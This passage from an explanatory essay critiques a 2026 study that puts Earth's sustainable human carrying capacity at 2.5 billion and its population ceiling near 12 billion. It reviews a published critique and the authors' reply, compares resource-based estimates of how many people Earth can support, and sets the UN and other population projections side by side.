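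Corey Bradshaw, the ecologist who led the 2026 study, and his colleagues wanted to avoid such assumptions. The team included Paul Ehrlich and Mathis Wackernagel, who helped to invent the ecological footprint. They calculated the growth rate of world population for each year since 1800 and plotted it against population size. From 1800 to 1949, the growth rate increased as population rose. The 1950s showed no clear pattern. From 1962 onwards, the growth rate fell as population rose, and the points lie very close to a straight line.

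The line is roughly

growth rate = 2.85 percent − 0.24 percent × population in billions.

The fitted line gives annual population growth of 2.1 percent at 3.1 billion people and 0.9 percent at 8.1 billion, close to the actual rates in 1962 and 2023. Growth reaches zero at about 12 billion. Bradshaw and colleagues give a range of 11.66 to 12.40 billion, which reflects only how tightly the points fit the line. They also fitted separate lines to seven regions, and the populations at which growth reaches zero in each region add up to between 10.9 and 14.9 billion.

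The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Population has risen every year since 1962, so anything that declined steadily over those years also declines steadily when plotted against population. The growth rate may simply have fallen with time. Our World in Data puts it at 2.2 percent in 1964 and 0.9 percent in 2023. A straight line through those two points, plotted against time, reaches zero in about 2064, when the population would be about 9.7 billion. Plotting against time instead of population therefore changes the estimate by more than 2 billion people, far more than the stated range.

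The dates are also doubtful. Bradshaw and colleagues expect population to reach the ceiling between 2067 and 2076, but on their line population approaches the ceiling more and more slowly. Starting from 8.1 billion in 2023, the line gives about 10.7 billion in 2073, with population still growing by 0.3 percent a year.

The paper's title is based on their second figure, 2.5 billion. They define this "sustainable carrying capacity" as the population when growth was fastest in the 1800 to 1949 phase. They date that peak to 1929–30, with growth of 1.1 percent, but the world had only about 2 billion people then. It had 2.5 billion in 1950, according to Prickly Paradigm Press' *The Technosphere and Human Population in the Anthropocene*, so the figure seems to match the end of the phase instead. The result also depends on stopping at 1949, because growth was about twice as fast in the early 1960s,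 when there were more than 3 billion people.

Even with the right year, it is unclear why the population at the time of fastest growth should be sustainable, because the peak is not a limit in either Cohen's model or the simplest model, which has a fixed K. In Cohen's model, growth is fastest when N equals L, when each additional person adds room for exactly one more. Population is still below its carrying capacity then, and the capacity keeps rising. In the simplest model, the growth rate is highest when the population is close to zero.

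The 2.5 billion and 12 billion figures both come from counts of people, not measurements of resources, so the calculation would be the same on a planet with twice as much farmland. Bradshaw and colleagues acknowledge that 12 billion is not the number the environment could sustain, because people now live partly off stocks such as fossil fuels.

They do offer two checks from outside the population data. One is an earlier economic estimate that 3.3 billion people could live in comfort, which they call remarkably close to theirs, though it is a third higher. The other is the footprint calculation, which does use resources. It gives 2.35 billion with a target of half an Earth but would give 4.7 billion with a target of one Earth, so its agreement with their estimate depends on the target they picked.

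### Haubrock's criticisms and the reply

The ecologist Phillip Haubrock published a comment in the same journal. Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues (2026) list and answer its seven criticisms in *Reply to comment on 'Global human population has surpassed Earth's sustainable carrying capacity'*.

Falling fertility explains the slowdown in population growth without any limit on resources. Demographers describe a transition in which death rates fall first, so population grows quickly, and then families become smaller, so growth slows. If people have fewer children because they want fewer, the slowdown doesn't show how many people Earth can support.

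Bradshaw and colleagues reply that the demographic transition is a description rather than an explanation, and has no fixed cause or order. In the Indian state of Kerala, women had about 1.8 children each in 1991, although incomes were modest. In Saudi Arabia, which was much richer, women averaged about 5.8 between 1980 and 2000. The theory also doesn't predict a nearly straight-line relationship between growth and population. Environmental limits could also work through people's choices, for example by making children more expensive or making the world feel crowded.

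Kerala does show that fertility depends on more than income. But according to the reply, Kerala's fertility is low because of schooling, public health services and the position of women, and none of those is a shortage of resources. Other facts in the original study also support Haubrock's view. Life expectancy rose throughout the slowdown, and growth slowed faster in richer regions, where people are least likely to go hungry. The slowdown began in 1962, eight years before humanity's footprint exceeded one Earth. If the expense of raising children counts as an environmental limit, high rents or long university courses might count too, and the limit would no longer have much to do with nature.

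Nobody has fully explained why fertility is falling. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick studied 236 countries since 1950, according to an abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). They found that the recent fall is concentrated in poor and middle-income countries and among less educated women, and that none of the usual explanations fits. They conjecture that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none.

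Haubrock's other criticisms were as follows.

| Criticism | Reply |
|---|---|
| The model does not suit human societies, which keep changing. | It only summarises the pattern so far. New technology or climate change could break the pattern. |
| World population is a poor measure of crowding and hides local differences. | Local data are too patchy to use, trade spreads shortages, and the regional results add up to a similar total. |
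| Population and environmental damage both rose over time, so they would correlate anyway. | This is a real danger, but the correlations were only supporting evidence and not proof of a cause. |
| A "sustainable" capacity depends on values. | Agreed. |
| The study favours population over institutions and technology. | Other researchers neglect population, although it clearly affects emissions. |
| The title claims more than the evidence shows. | The title is about sustainable capacity, "not a fixed biophysical ceiling". |

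Bradshaw and colleagues write that a sustainable carrying capacity "cannot be value-free", because it depends on the least consumption people will accept, on fairness and on how much environmental risk to take. They then call the choice between targets of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 Earths inconsequential, since humanity exceeds all three. The choice doesn't affect whether people are using too much, but it does change the population estimate, which rises from 2.35 billion at 0.5 Earths to 3.3 billion at 0.7.

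The publicity is also hard to reconcile with the defence of the title. Flinders University announced in *Global human population pushing Earth past breaking point* that Earth "has already exceeded its ability to support the global population sustainably". A breaking point sounds like a fixed limit. The paper was downloaded nearly 23,000 times in its first month, according to ConservationBytes' *Global human population pushing Earth past breaking point* (2026), and most readers probably saw the population estimate but not the condition attached to it.

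### Present behaviour or achievable technology

Estimates differ because researchers disagree about whether to assume that people will keep living as they do now. Some assume they will. Tucker (2020), in *We know how many people the earth can support*, puts the limit at 3 billion "modern industrialized humans". He agrees that people should consume less, but expects the growth of the global middle class to overwhelm any strategy that relies only on reducing consumption. Rees, in *Overshoot*, is equally sceptical about politically acceptable technical solutions. The case for this approach is that there is plenty of evidence about how people live now, whereas describing a reformed world requires guesswork. Humanity has also never shown much willingness to limit its consumption deliberately.

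Others think people have always created their own carrying capacity. In *Earth's Carrying Capacity for Human Life Is More Than You Think* (Erraticus, 2018), Ted Nordhaus, a founder of the Breakthrough Institute, points out that people have cleared forests and bred better crops and animals for tens of thousands of years. He also argues that demand for material goods levels off, since few people want more than about 3,000 calories a day and families don't want cars the size of articulated lorries.

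The number of people Earth can feed depends heavily on how they farm and eat. In 2020 Dieter Gerten and colleagues calculated how many people farmers could feed while respecting limits on land clearing, water use, nitrogen pollution and the loss of wild species. They estimated 3.4 billion with today's farming, and 10.2 billion if farmers moved crops to better places and managed water and nutrients well, and if people wasted less food and ate less meat. In a summary in Kurier, Swiaczny similarly concludes that Earth could feed the 10.3 billion people the United Nations expects, but not under present conditions.

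Several studies have asked what a decent life requires beyond food. Joel Millward-Hopkins and colleagues (2020) estimated that providing the basics, such as a modest home at a comfortable temperature, clean water, a washing machine, a phone, schools, hospitals and some travel, would take about 15 gigajoules of energy per person a year with the best available technology. At that rate, ten billion people in 2050 would use about 60 percent less energy than the world uses now.

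Jason Hickel and Dylan Sullivan (2024) reached a similar conclusion for materials as well as energy. They estimated that decent living standards for 8.5 billion people would take 30 percent of current resource use. At that standard, today's resource use could support about 28 billion people. If today's use is 1.7 times what nature can sustain, the sustainable number would be about 17 billion. This calculation is rough because the footprint behind the 1.7 figure doesn't measure the same things as their 30 percent. Neither Hickel nor Sullivan proposes a population of that size.

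These figures describe what is technically possible with very equal distribution, and most people in rich countries would consider 15 gigajoules a severe cut. Daniel O'Neill and colleagues (2018) looked instead at what countries actually achieve and found that the world could probably meet everybody's basic physical needs within environmental limits. But if countries kept turning resources into well-being as they do now, giving everybody a highly satisfying life would take two to six times the sustainable level of resource use.

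The problem with estimates based on present behaviour is that they hold diets, farming and energy fixed, while population changes so slowly that a voluntary fall to 3 billion would take at least a century or two. People who base their estimates on achievable technology need to explain who will adopt it and by when, because emissions and species loss continue in the meantime.

### How many people there will be

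Demographers project population from births, deaths and migration, without setting any limit on food or energy, so their projections are not estimates of carrying capacity, although they are often mistaken for them. *World Population Prospects 2024* (United Nations, 2024), the UN Population Division's current edition, projects that population will rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. It puts the chance of a peak this century at 80 percent, compared with about 30 percent in the projections of a decade earlier. The projection for 2100 is 700 million lower than it was a decade earlier, according to a United Nations (2024) announcement.

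Women now have 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990, but the world's population is still growing, largely because there are so many young women. The United Nations attributes 79 percent of the increase up to 2054 to this momentum.

Other forecasters expect a different peak:

| Projection | Peak population | Date of peak |
|---|---|---|
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick | 9.0 billion | 2056 |
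| United Nations, 2024 | 10.3 billion | mid-2080s |
| IIASA, central scenario | about 10 billion | around 2080 |
| Bradshaw and colleagues' line | 11.7 to 12.4 billion | 2067 to 2076 |

The first row comes from a report by the Chinese outlet 红星新闻, *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). It puts the population peak three decades before the UN does, as Aris (2026) notes in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick think world fertility has probably already fallen below the level that keeps a population constant, and the trends in 219 countries are still downward. Bradshaw and colleagues' line agrees best with the UN's high-fertility scenario, so recent births are moving away from that line.

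*What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (IIASA, 2026) describes four scenarios in which the population in 2300 ranges from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion. In the central scenario, women eventually have 1.75 children each, and population falls to about 4.2 billion without any shortage. That is below the 4.7 billion that the footprint method gives for one Earth at today's consumption.

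For this century, population size is less uncertain than how people will live. The projected peaks of 9.0 billion and 10.3 billion differ by about 13 percent of the larger figure, while in the grain example the same fields can feed four times as many people on one diet as on the other.
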